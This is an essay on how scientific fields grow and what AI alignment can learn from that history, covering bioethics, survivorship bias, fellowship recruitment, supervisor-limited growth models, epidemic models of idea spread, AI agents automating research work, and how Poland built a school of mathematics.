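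Foundations helped give these people somewhere to work. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the Hastings Center, which held workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Early staff members wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report on research with human subjects and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists.

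None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Hospitals soon needed ethicists too. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in only 4.3% of larger hospitals. After a presidential commission recommended them and published a model law, the figure reached 60% in 1985.

Robert Baker's history *Before Bioethics*, which Muehlhauser quotes, attributes this to the gap American doctors had left in medical ethics. European doctors faced the same new machines and scandals but kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch medical association, for example, negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. This comparison suggests that the institutes don't deserve all the credit, since the same $10–20 million would probably have achieved less in the Netherlands.

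It is harder to say whether bioethicists made progress in research. They had students, jobs and a body of work that others used, so some of them were productive researchers in the usual sense. But *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* became a standard text partly because medical schools suddenly needed one and had few alternatives. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence that its answers were right. Doctors complained that bioethicists lacked medical knowledge and were too cautious about new treatments, and people still disagree about whether the change was good overall. The clearest practical benefit Baker reports is that ethics committees reduced the distress caused by chaotic decisions in hospitals.

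Alignment could gain influence in the same way. If a government requires companies next year to test their models for deception, it will have to use whichever tests exist. Courses would then fill up and jobs would appear, even if the tests were poor. Machine-learning researchers can at least look for models that pass a test and then deceive someone, which is a firmer check than medical ethics had.

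### The courses nobody remembers

Historians write about the phage course because molecular biology succeeded. This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from successes without looking at failures that may have shared their features. Suppose that 100 groups each tried to start a new science with a summer course, that 80 of the courses were residential, and that ten of the sciences flourished for reasons unrelated to teaching. About eight of those ten would have had a residential course. Someone who studied only the ten could easily conclude that newcomers need to live together, even though about 80% of the failures also had residential courses.

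Muehlhauser's study has this bias too. He chose cases that resembled research on AI risk as it was in 2016 and that had helpful written sources. Two of his cases, cryonics and nanotechnology, failed but are famous. A field that disappeared after two summer schools in the 1950s would have left too little material for him to choose it.

A fair sample of courses would have to come from lists made before anyone knew the results, such as laboratories' summer programmes, foundations' grant records and announcements in scientific journals. A researcher could take every new course from 1945 to 1975 and use documents of the time to record its length, its entry requirements, whether students used shared materials and whether any laboratory was ready to take the students. The researcher would then look up each student's publications 20 years later. A course whose student list was lost should stay in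 the sample as a missing result, because the records of failed courses are the most likely to be lost. As in a fellowship trial, detecting a feature that doubled the success rate from 10% to 20% would take about 400 cases.

This would be a lot of work, but one funder's records could provide a smaller version. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants, worth $451 million, to build up geriatric medicine in the United States. According to Muehlhauser, many of the projects it funded worked quite well and some were disappointing. Comparing the successes with the disappointments would be more informative than another history of a famous course.

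Many historians have a deeper objection to looking for lessons in this way. An essay in the magazine Asterisk criticises what it calls "naive history of science", which treats science as steady progress towards the present and assumes that studying past discoveries will help to produce new ones. James Conant, a president of Harvard, hoped that historical case studies would give citizens a feel for science, but according to the essay they produced neither better chemists nor better policymakers. The essay compares the history of science to a branching tree on which most branches are dead ends. Nineteenth-century inventors, for example, built many different machines for cyclists who wanted different things, and someone who traces only the ancestors of today's bicycle will miss most of them.

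Two of the essay's examples are useful for judging courses. Thomas Kuhn interviewed the physicists who had created quantum mechanics and found their accounts of their own work unreliable. Conway's memoirs and the tributes by Delbrück's friends call for the same caution. Later sociologists proposed using the same kinds of cause to explain why scientists accepted or rejected a theory, whether or not it turned out to be true. By that reasoning, anyone who credits shared lunches for the rise of behavioural economics should check whether George Katona's less successful followers also had lunch together.

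Comparisons within one field avoid some of these problems, because the subject and many of the outside conditions stay the same. One example is Delbrück's phage course and his later workshops on a fungus. Muehlhauser describes another from Steven Teles's history of conservative lawyers in America. Their first public-interest law firms each served a region and depended on local businessmen, who abandoned free-market principles whenever they stood to gain from government help. After a critical report in 1980, donors moved their money to firms that specialised in particular issues, and two of these built a strong record at the Supreme Court. The courts had become more conservative by then, so the new design was not the only cause of this success, but it can at least be compared with the regional design that failed.

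Teles warns against making "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations, which were adapted to the weaknesses of one movement at one time. He prefers that funders try a variety of approaches and learn from the results. He also notes that the successful donors trusted their own judgement of people more than measured outcomes. This advice has the same selection bias as the rest, because books are rarely written about donors who trusted their judgement and were wrong.

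### Should alignment recruit widely?

Alignment also attracted public attention early. Nick Bostrom's popular book *Superintelligence* impressed Elon Musk and Bill Gates in 2014 and 2015, when perhaps a few dozen people were working on the problem. Muehlhauser's account would lead us to expect machine-learning researchers to shut the newcomers out. Some did dismiss them, but safety papers are now common at the large machine-learning conferences. The most likely reasons are that alignment offered grants and jobs, and that language models began to show some of the faults people had warned about. Smalley could not test an assembler because none existed, but a sceptical researcher could test a language model for deception in an afternoon. Alignment researchers have got on less well with AI ethics researchers.

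People in the field disagree about whether to keep recruiting widely, through student groups, popular books and introductory courses that take almost anyone. Critics worry that this lowers standards. It can, and in cryonics, an extreme example, a television repairman with no scientific training took charge of the bodies at Chatsworth. But alignment fellowships have entrance tests and mentors, and a large reading course needn't make them less strict. Standards are more at risk in work that goes straight to a forum or conference, because other groups rarely try to reproduce alignment results.

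Outreach may also do little more than lengthen the list of applicants. Suppose it doubled the 2,200 applicants for the 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, that the new applicants were as able as the old, and that ability follows a bell curve. If MATS could identify the best 120 perfectly, the average ability of those admitted would rise by about 0.3 standard deviations. If its tests correlated at only 0.3 with later research performance, the gain would be less than 0.1. MATS would also have to reject another 2,200 people, some of whom would have spent months preparing. For a fellowship this selective, improving the tests would probably help more than attracting more applicants.

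Some critics also fear that alignment courses supply AI companies with staff for work other than alignment. The evidence about the selective programmes is reasonable. If MATS's employment figures are right, at most about a quarter of its earlier alumni can have gone into general AI development. Much less is known about the broad courses, where the worry matters most, because BlueDot's count of alumni in AI safety jobs leaves out about six in seven participants. Most of them presumably went on with what they were doing before. Those who already worked for AI companies can't have learned much about building stronger models from 30 hours of reading and discussion. BlueDot could check by tracing 200 random alumni, which would give the share in general AI development to within about seven percentage points.

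A harder version of this objection is that even a course that produced only dedicated alignment researchers could speed up AI development. Training models on human preferences began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. Supporters reply that companies would have found such methods anyway, and that a model that doesn't follow its users' wishes is hardly safer. Records of alumni's employers can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the alumni do in their jobs.

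The best argument for wide recruitment is that nobody knows in advance where exceptional people are. Marius Hobbhahn was given a book about superintelligence and later founded Apollo Research. If one student in 10,000 turns out like him, giving out 10,000 books is cheap. But his story has survivorship bias too, since nobody has followed the other students who were given such a book. Smalley's case suggests that recruits also need established research to join. Drexler's book reached exactly the kind of scientist Drexler needed, but there was no established research on assemblers, and Smalley worked on other kinds of nanotechnology. Hobbhahn, by contrast, could get a grant and then a place at MATS.

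Public interest can also be valuable without producing any researchers. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Congress passed most of the country's main environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s, though luck played a large part. Muehlhauser found that environmental groups had almost no role in a 1969 law that became one of their best tools. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, a requirement that was nearly left out of the final text. Supporters of alignment may likewise get useful laws that they couldn't have planned. People who run courses to build public interest should state that purpose and judge the courses by what citizens and officials learn, not by how many alumni take research jobs.

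Some organisers think AI safety has made the opposite mistake and concentrated too much on research. In an Effective Altruism Forum post asking what the new field of AI welfare could learn from AI safety, guneyulasturker cited a common complaint that the talent pipeline had become "over-optimized for researchers". One commenter replied that AI safety had assumed without good reason that any capable AI would resemble an animal or a person, with a single viewpoint and its own goals, and had neglected safer ways to organise intelligence. The commenter recommended Drexler's writing on AI as a starting point.

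One post and one reply are weak evidence of what organisers believe, but the two complaints need different remedies. If the field lacks managers, communicators and policy staff, broad courses are a sensible way to find them. If it has framed the problem too narrowly, recruiting more people won't help much while they all read the same syllabus. An introductory course could give one week to a serious critic of the field and ask students to list which planned experiments would be pointless if the critic were right.

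## Supervisors, jobs and automation as limits on growth

Wide recruitment brings more people to alignment, but they need supervisors to teach them research and jobs afterwards. Simple arithmetic shows how much a shortage of either can limit a field's growth.

### A model of growth

Suppose a field has 600 researchers, roughly Stephen McAleese's figure for technical AI safety in 2025. A share *m* of them can supervise, and each supervisor takes *k* trainees a year. A share *c* of the trainees become researchers, and a share *d* of existing researchers leave each year. The field's yearly growth rate is then

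*g* = *mkc* − *d*

If *m* = 0.15, *k* = 2, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, the field has 90 supervisors, who take 180 trainees, and 90 of these become researchers. After 30 researchers leave, the field has grown by 60 people, or 10%, in a year. At that rate it doubles in about seven years.

These values are guesses, but two of them can be roughly checked against MATS, which has about 100 mentors and 120 places in each cohort. A hundred mentors would be 17% of 600 researchers, and a mentor who took part in two cohorts a year would guide about 2.4 fellows. The value of *c*, the share of trainees who become researchers, is much less certain. If it were only 23%, as on the early phage courses, the field would grow by about 2% a year and take 37 years to double. If it were less than one in six, the field would shrink.

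McAleese estimated growth of 21% a year, about twice the model's figure. The model covers only the growth a field produces by training its own newcomers, so most of the difference probably comes from people who never had an alignment apprenticeship, such as machine-learning researchers who changed topic.

Doubling the number of places on introductory courses would leave the number of new researchers the same. If 360 people a year used to finish a course and look for a supervisor, and half found one, only a quarter would find one once 720 were looking. The field gains only if supervisors can pick better trainees from the longer list. If this raised *c* from 0.50 to 0.55, growth would rise from 10% to 11.5%.

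Programmes could instead give each supervisor four trainees. If each trainee then got half the attention and was half as likely to succeed, growth would again be 10%, but the number who trained each year without becoming researchers would triple, from 90 to 270. The success rate may fall by less than half, and if *c* fell only to 0.35, growth would be 16%. A programme that wants to expand therefore needs to know how quickly results get worse as supervisors take on more trainees, which it can learn from its own records.

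New researchers also can't supervise straight away. Suppose that a share *q* of those who remain in the field start supervising τ years after their training. Under steady growth,

*g* + *d* = *kcq* e^(−(*g* + *d*)τ)

The exponential term is there because today's new supervisors come from an earlier, smaller cohort, some of whom have left. With a delay of five years and *q* at 32%, growth is 10% and about 15% of researchers are supervisors, as before. Growth is 13% with a three-year delay and 7% with an eight-year delay.

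The delay matters most when a field tries to speed up. Suppose better organisation let each supervisor guide four trainees as well as they had guided two. Growth would jump to 25% at first, then settle at about 17%, because the field would fill with people too junior to supervise and the share of supervisors would fall from 15% to 11%.

### Ideas that spread like infections

Researchers have fitted related equations to records of how fields grew. *The power of a good idea*, by Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias, David Kaiser and colleagues, models the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation in physics, as a slow infection. Kaiser had already traced how physicists learned the method from one another. The team went through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams.

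In the simplest epidemic model, known as SIR, a susceptible person who meets an infected one can become infected at once, and may later recover. This suits a rumour better than a method that takes years to learn. The team's second model, SEI, therefore adds a group of people who have met the idea but don't yet use it:

- d*S*/d*t* = Λ − β*SI*/*N* − μ*S*
- d*E*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − ε*E* − μ*E*
- d*I*/d*t* = ε*E* − μ*I*

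*S* is the number of susceptible physicists, *E* the number exposed to the diagrams, *I* the number who use them in published work, and *N* the total. New physicists arrive at rate Λ, and β measures how readily users pass the idea on through contact. Exposed people take 1/ε years on average to become users, and a share μ of each group leaves every year. In alignment, *E* corresponds fairly well to interested people and *I* to researchers.

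Diagrams also had opponents. Lev Landau, the leading Soviet theorist, told a graduate student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. The third model, SEIZ, adds a group of sceptics, *Z*, who also recruit:

- d*S*/d*t* = Λ − β*SI*/*N* − *bSZ*/*N* − μ*S*
- d*E*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)β*SI*/*N* + (1 − *l*)*bSZ*/*N* − ρ*EI*/*N* − ε*E* − μ*E*
- d*I*/d*t* = *p*β*SI*/*N* + ρ*EI*/*N* + ε*E* − μ*I*
- d*Z*/d*t* = *lbSZ*/*N* − μ*Z*

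Here *b* is the rate of influential contact with sceptics. Each of these contacts produces another sceptic with probability *l* and otherwise only makes the person curious. A contact with a user immediately produces a new user with probability *p*. The term with ρ lets exposed people learn faster by meeting more users.

The table gives each model's average error, in authors per data point, and its estimate of R₀. R₀ is the number of new users one user would produce over a career if everyone else were susceptible.

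| Country | Error, SIR | Error, SEI | Error, SEIZ | R₀, SIR | R₀, SEI | R₀, SEIZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7 | 23 | 15 |
| Japan | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 17 | 105 | 65 |
| Soviet Union | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6 | 56 | 25 |

Bettencourt and colleagues prefer the SEIZ model, partly because it fits best and partly because it allows for repeated contact, which they know from the history was important. In its best fit for the United States, once a fifth of the community used the diagrams, an exposed physicist was about 12 times as likely to take them up through further contact as through unaided study. The SEI model, which leaves out repeated contact, gave learning times of only five to eight months in Japan and the Soviet Union. That is too short, since most of the physicists publishing with the diagrams were graduate students, whose training took years.

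The numbers are shaky. SEIZ has 12 adjustable values and SIR has seven, counting the starting size of each group, so SEIZ should fit better whether or not it is a better description. In the best American fit, at least five of the 12, including μ, ρ and Λ, lie at or very near limits the team set in advance, so the data did not really determine them. *On the transmission dynamics of knowledge* (Cintron-Arias, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2005), a short note by four of the same people, put R₀ at 13 for the United States and Britain, 12 for Japan and 15 for the Soviet Union. Japan ranks last there, although it ranks first in every column of the table.

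The models differ less on why R₀ is large. People who learned the diagrams could teach them for many years, so each user produced many others even though the method spread slowly. In the growth model above, a researcher produces three new researchers over a career (*mkc*/*d*). If half as many people left each year, that number would rise to six, but yearly growth would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. Keeping researchers in a field is therefore valuable, but the benefit takes a long time to appear.

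*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) fitted a similar model to six more fields, including quantum computing and bird flu. The typical apprenticeship lasted between 1.4 and five years. That is a reasonable minimum for how long an alignment trainee needs before supervising others, since a first paper seldom makes someone a good supervisor. Repeated contact with users, which was so important for the diagrams, made little difference in most of these fields. People stopped publishing on the topic after about six months to ten years, much sooner than the diagram models suggest. Even the ten-year figure implies that about 10% leave each year, which would halve growth in the example to 5%. But many of these authors were probably visitors who contributed a paper or two, and losing them harms a field less than losing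 a supervisor.

In the equations, recruiting susceptible people to a competing idea has the same effect as vaccinating them, so the sceptics can also represent people who choose other work over alignment. A machine-learning graduate who takes a job making models more capable may think alignment is important, but is no more available to an alignment group than someone who thinks it is nonsense.

### Applicants, posts and money

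Plenty of people want to start working on alignment. MATS had about 18 applicants for each place in summer 2026, ARENA's latest course had 21 and Anthropic's fellowship had more than 60. These ratios exaggerate how many people are waiting, because the places are in training rather than jobs and the same people often apply to several programmes. But employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said that good research judgement was hard to find. The field is short of people who can direct research, and another introductory course would do little to relieve that shortage in the next few years.

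A field can get more supervision from the people it already has. If 20% of researchers supervised instead of 15%, growth would rise to 15% a year and the field would double in five years. Some researchers who could supervise presumably don't because it takes time from their own work and earns them little credit. Funders could pay for that time. Research managers like those at MATS also save mentors some time.

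An average for the whole field can also hide a branch with hardly any supervisors. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, although much other safety work is meant to help indirectly. They admit that which work counts is debatable. If such a branch had 20 researchers and three could supervise, they would add three researchers a year while one left. At that growth rate of 10% a year, the branch would take about 17 years to reach 100 people unless researchers moved in from elsewhere.

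The model also assumes a job for everyone who succeeds. In the example, 90 people become researchers each year and 30 leave, so employers must create 60 new posts. If budgets stay flat, 90 people compete for 30 vacancies. Only one trainee in six then gets a post, however good the training, and the workforce does not grow.

Funding therefore has to grow as fast as the workforce. MATS's residency pays at least $155,000 a year. At that salary, 600 researchers cost $93 million a year, not counting offices, taxes and computing. Growth of 10% a year adds about $9 million in the first year, and after seven years the total has nearly doubled. A foundation that pays for a large fellowship but not for the jobs that follow may mostly be training staff for AI companies, which can afford to hire them.

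### Hiring people who already have the skills

A field can also grow by recruiting people who have already learned most of the job. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in consultancies that offer machine-learning services. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 suitable firms, with about 3.3 million employees. They defined a skilled person as someone who could train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why a training run had failed. They estimated that the firms employed 1,121 such people, with an 80% range of 252 to 3,165.

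The team got this figure from LinkedIn profiles, using keyword searches and language models to judge who qualified. On 585 profiles that people had also rated by hand, the combined method identified 79% of the skilled people and wrongly accepted 7% of the rest. Across 3.3 million profiles, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false positives. The team corrected for this by assuming in advance how common skilled staff were, from 10% in small firms to 0.1% in the largest, so the total depends heavily on those assumptions.

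The published estimates may be too low. As a check, Schons and colleagues ran the method on well-known AI companies, and it found nine skilled people among Anthropic's 2,000 staff. They blame this on missing profile data and on assumptions meant for consultancies. But they had the profile data for OpenAI, and the method still found only 96 people among 6,500, although each of the three language models had picked out about 400 or more. The team's summary, "low thousands", is plausible, but the true number could easily lie outside the published range.

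The practical test is more convincing. The team approached 97 companies, some of them outside the list of 403, and 20 applied. Eight did a three-day trial with the equivalent of two full-time staff, adding a method for making a model forget information to an existing research codebase. Three scored above 90% and were clearly recommended, and two more were recommended conditionally. Two firms worked for free, and the others' prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour. Over a 2,000-hour year that is $90,000 to $700,000 a person, so the lowest rate is less than the cost of a MATS resident and the highest is several times as much.

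Even the best firms wanted a senior alignment researcher to set the direction and say what a good result would be. Hiring consultants therefore saves the time needed to teach engineering, but it still takes supervisors' time. If all 1,121 people began alignment work tomorrow and each supervisor could guide two, they would need about 560 supervisors, but the field in the example has 90. Experienced engineers probably need less attention than students. If one supervisor could direct eight of them, they would need about 140 supervisors, which is still more than the field has.

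Another reason for caution is that most early users of Feynman diagrams were young, while older physicists mostly kept to the methods they knew. But a consultant's job is to learn a client's methods, and in the trial some did so in three days when the task was well defined. It seems sensible to give such firms a few contracts for tools, replications and large experiments, but nobody should expect them to supply research agendas.

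### Do researchers' efforts add up?

All of this arithmetic is about headcount, and more people may not mean faster progress. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer with the vision and drive to lead research almost always sets off in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists, worked on programmes that did not help each other, and later arrivals with their own ideas sped up neither. Assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double the speed of one such leader. Soares had tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and had failed.

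Soares illustrated the worry with a deliberately crude model. If every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study, a hundred leaders would need as long as one. He accepted that real approaches take different amounts of time, and concluded that extra leaders would shorten the wait somewhat, but perhaps not by much. He did not think anyone was doing something wrong, since young sciences often grow this way.

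One reader replied that this model's result depends entirely on every approach taking a fixed 30 years. If each approach instead took 30 years on average, with the same chance of success every year, the first success among ten independent approaches would come after three years on average, as if ten people had shared one project perfectly. This is correct, but assuming that an approach is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its thirtieth is equally extreme. If each approach needed 20 years of groundwork and then ten more years on average, the first success among ten would still take 21 years on average. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work has to happen in sequence, which nobody knows for alignment.

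Others objected that most approaches will fail, so the field should explore many. If each had an independent 5% chance of working, 20 of them would give a 64% chance that at least one did. Failures also help later researchers, who can read about a dead end in a week instead of spending years on it. One reader pointed to large, concentrated projects that had worked, and another listed ones that hadn't, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and several spacecraft that never flew. Memorable examples are poor evidence for either side, for the same reason that famous courses are.

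Some readers blamed the field's incentives, saying that alignment forums reward an original framework, whereas academic journals make people build on earlier work. Another reader saw the opposite pressure, saying that many newcomers have their own research ideas but believe they must fit into someone else's agenda to get paid. If so, funders have more influence over the number of research directions than Soares's account suggests.

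Other sciences provide a little data. Bettencourt and colleagues found that in each of the six fields they studied, the number of new papers in a year rose as a power of the number of new authors. Doubling the number of new authors came with about 2.5 times as many papers in carbon nanotube research, but only 1.7 times as many in prion research. In quantum computing, papers at first rose in proportion to new authors. After new algorithms and experiments in the mid-1990s, a doubling of new authors came with 2.6 times as many papers. One explanation is that researchers could now build on each other's results, though the team suspected that money and press attention also helped. A field can also publish more papers without getting closer to solving its problem.

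In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur studied co-authorship in eight fields. Each field began as small, unconnected groups of co-authors that later joined into a much larger network. Alignment's separate programmes may therefore be a sign of its youth. But such a study would be less likely to include fields whose groups never joined up.

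Soares seems mostly right about conceptual research, where people disagree about what the problem is, but he is less convincing about experimental work. Two groups studying the same open model with the same software can check and extend each other's results, even if their leaders have different theories. A fellowship that places people in experimental teams can reasonably expect their work to accumulate. A fellowship for theorists should hope that a few of them find a better approach than their mentors did, and should not judge them by how well they fit in.

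### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do some of the work that a trainee used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many of the hardest, so the 46% does not apply to research as a whole. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

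One finding of the consultancy study is already out of date. In 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 failed the same trial in all 16 attempts, scoring 30 to 40%, and Schons and colleagues concluded that AI could not replace good consultants. OpenAI's figure rose so fast in seven months that a funder should repeat the trial with current models before signing a long contract.

Longer tasks still need people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, September 2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that hard-to-automate work could slow progress as it takes up more of researchers' time.

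Suppose a trainee spends five weeks of a project writing code and running experiments, and another five choosing the question, interpreting the results and discussing them. If coding agents did the first part instantly, the project would take five weeks instead of ten, and better agents could not shorten it further. The trainee would also bring the supervisor finished results twice as often, so a supervisor who had time for two trainees might now have time for only one.

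Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, is evidence that automating tasks need not speed up a whole laboratory. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The news site Decrypt reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, since an agent can finish many small tasks while computing power or human decisions limit the overall pace. That may already be changing. The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

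Agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, nearly four times the starting salary of a MATS resident. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but a nonprofit pays the full price. If alignment groups come to depend on agents as heavily, computing could replace salaries as their largest cost, and the same grant would employ fewer people.

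Most of the employers MATS interviewed still wanted people to run experiments, so it is too early to say that junior alignment jobs are disappearing. Routine experimental work will probably shrink first, because AI agents are already good at the parts with a clear right answer. Everyone will then spend more of their time judging results, and people who can do that well are already scarce.

The field's growth depends on how supervisors respond to agents. Those who find agents cheaper and less demanding than students may take fewer students. If *k* fell from two to one in the growth model, growth would drop to 2.5% a year and the field would need 28 years to double. Research output might still rise for several years, which would hide the slowdown until the present supervisors began to leave. But if agents handled routine questions and debugging, supervisors might manage three trainees each,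 and growth would be 17.5% a year.

OpenAI shows signs of how this could go. According to Kahn, some teams there have dropped their office hours because agents now give the help that colleagues used to. This frees experienced people's time, but it also removes a chance for newcomers to hear that their question was a bad one.

Training programmes should adapt to this before they have to. Agents can often finish tasks alone that take about as long as MATS's longest coding test. A better test might be to give applicants an experiment that an agent has completed, with a hidden flaw, and ask whether they believe the result. Fellows could spend less time writing routine code and more time deciding which experiments to run. They should still do some experiments by hand, because it is hard for people to notice that an agent has measured the wrong thing if they have never made that mistake themselves.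 To check how much hand work is needed, MATS could give a random half of a cohort a generous budget for agents, then ask both halves to find the flaws in the same papers.

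## How small and isolated countries have entered new sciences

In the growth model, a field's supervisors train all its new researchers. A country with no supervisors would never get started unless someone learned the subject abroad and came back, or someone who already knew it moved there. Many countries have solved this problem in at least one science. Poland did so in mathematics, and within about ten years of its independence in 1918, mathematicians from abroad were sending papers to Warsaw.

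### One branch of mathematics

Before the First World War, Russia, Germany and Austria ruled Polish territory between them, and Polish mathematicians had little to do with one another. Wacław Sierpiński, who taught in Lwów (now Lviv), met some of the others in Kraków in 1911. He recalled in *The Warsaw School of Mathematics and the Present State of Mathematics* that one studied geometry, another differential equations, another analytic functions and another the history of mathematics, while he studied set theory and number theory. Some had reputations abroad, he wrote, but "there was no Polish mathematics". They had no common problems and couldn't check one another's work.

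Towards the end of the First World War, a Warsaw foundation asked Polish scientists what their disciplines needed. Zygmunt Janiszewski, a young topologist, answered that mathematicians should concentrate on one branch in which Poland already had enough able people. He wanted them to start a journal for that branch alone. *Mathematics in Poland Today* quotes his aim of becoming "the technical centre of mathematical publication in this one field". He expected that foreign authors would then send manuscripts to Poland and ask Polish mathematicians for help in making contacts.

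He chose set theory and its neighbours, topology and mathematical logic. Set theorists compare infinite collections. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because doubling pairs each whole number with exactly one even number, but there are more points on a line than whole numbers. Topologists study the properties of shapes that don't change when the shapes are stretched or bent. Sierpiński thought that a mathematician needed several years to master one or at most two branches. Set theory was only about 40 years old, so a student had less to read before reaching an unsolved problem. According to BookOfProofs' *Janiszewski, Zygmunt*, Janiszewski also believed that Poland could lead in mathematics quickly, whereas other sciences needed money the country didn't have.

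Janiszewski, Sierpiński and Stefan Mazurkiewicz all became professors in Warsaw, and the first volume of their journal, *Fundamenta Mathematicae*, came out in 1920. Duda (1995), in *Fundamenta Mathematicae, Studia Mathematica, Acta Arithmetica*, counts it as the first specialised journal in mathematics. The first volume had only Polish authors, but they wrote mostly in French so that foreigners could read it. It also listed unsolved problems, which gave Polish mathematicians the common questions that Sierpiński had found lacking in 1911. Janiszewski died of influenza in January 1920, aged 31, before the volume appeared.

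Before the journal began, Janiszewski and Mazurkiewicz ran a wartime topology seminar in Warsaw, where they often argued with each other in front of the students. One of those students, Kazimierz Kuratowski, finished his doctorate in 1921 and six years later became a professor in Lwów, where he supervised his own students. A newcomer in Warsaw could therefore hear about an open problem in a seminar, discuss it with people working on related ones and publish the solution in a journal that specialists abroad read.

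One of the journal's best-known results is by Stefan Banach, an analyst in Lwów, and Alfred Tarski, a young logician in Warsaw. In 1924 they proved that a solid ball can be divided into a finite number of pieces and reassembled into two balls, each as large as the original. The pieces are too irregular to have a volume, so the volumes needn't add up. The proof depends on the axiom of choice, a disputed assumption about infinite collections that Sierpiński had already been studying, though in 1911 he would have had hardly anyone in Poland to discuss such a result with.

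### How much credit the plan deserves

Janiszewski was organising strengths that Poland already had. He had taken his doctorate in Paris, and he recommended areas in which he and his colleagues had already done important work. Mazurkiewicz had been Sierpiński's student in Lwów. Sierpiński spent the war interned in Russia, where he worked with leading set theorists in Moscow. Józef Puzyna of Lwów had also written an early textbook of sorts, a two-volume work on analytic functions that covered set theory and topology.

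Poland also had logicians. The historian Małgorzata Przeniosło notes that Jan Łukasiewicz came to Warsaw from Lwów in 1915 and that Stanisław Leśniewski soon received a chair there too. Janiszewski included logic in the journal partly to bring such people together. Woleński, in *Foundations of Mathematics and Mathematical Practice*, credits the programme with much of the later growth of Polish logic, set theory and topology. He adds that it let researchers study the foundations of mathematics by any accepted method, without first taking a side in the philosophical disputes that divided mathematicians elsewhere.

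Timing also helped. The University of Warsaw became a Polish institution again in 1915, and the new state had chairs to fill after 1918. If Janiszewski had published his article in 1908, the three founders would have had no university in Warsaw where they could teach in Polish. Posts later became scarce again, and Tarski, one of the century's most important logicians, supported himself for years by teaching in a secondary school.

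Lwów's mathematicians became famous for a different branch from Warsaw's. Banach and his colleagues developed functional analysis, which treats whole functions as points in a space, and founded their own specialised journal, *Studia Mathematica*, in 1929. Warsaw's choice of set theory therefore probably mattered less than having a group who worked on the same problems. But the two cities aren't independent cases, because Lwów's mathematicians also published in the Warsaw journal and could copy its format.

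Concentrating on one branch disadvantaged mathematicians who worked in others. Stanisław Zaremba, one of the best-known Polish mathematicians, studied differential equations in Kraków, and a journal of set theory was of no use to him. The choice could also have gone wrong, so Poland's success is subject to survivorship bias. The plan probably helped a capable but scattered group work together sooner, but its success is much weaker evidence that a country with no such group could create one by choosing a topic.

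### Visits to Trieste

Abdus Salam tried to solve a different problem, the isolation of trained scientists who have no colleagues nearby. After taking a doctorate at Cambridge, he returned to Pakistan in 1951 to teach in Lahore, where nobody else worked on his part of theoretical physics. He went back to Cambridge in 1954 and later shared a Nobel Prize. Salam blamed isolation for his departure and that of many others like him. A theorist in Lahore received journals late and couldn't ask anyone whether an idea was already out of date. Much of what he needed was tacit knowledge, which he couldn't have learned from journals anyway. Pakistan Link, a community newspaper, describes the result as a "cruel choice" between giving up physics and giving up one's country.

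At a 1960 conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he attended for Pakistan, Abdus Salam proposed an international centre where scientists from poor countries could do advanced research alongside colleagues from rich ones, according to *SALAM, Muhammad Abdus*, a catalogue of his papers by Richmond, Newman and Harper. When the agency debated the plan in 1962, most industrialised countries opposed it, while countries in South America, Africa and the Middle East strongly supported it. One critic called theoretical physics the Rolls-Royce of the sciences and said that developing countries needed only bullock carts. Pakistan Link quotes Salam as wanting scientists from poor countries to have "a place of their own" that they could use without asking anyone for favours.

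The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) opened in 1964 in Trieste, an Italian port close to the Eastern bloc, and began its associateships the same year. Associates kept their posts in developing countries but were entitled to visit Trieste three times over several years. Later rules set the period at six years and allowed up to 90 days per visit, so an associate who used the full allowance would spend about an eighth of the six years in Trieste.

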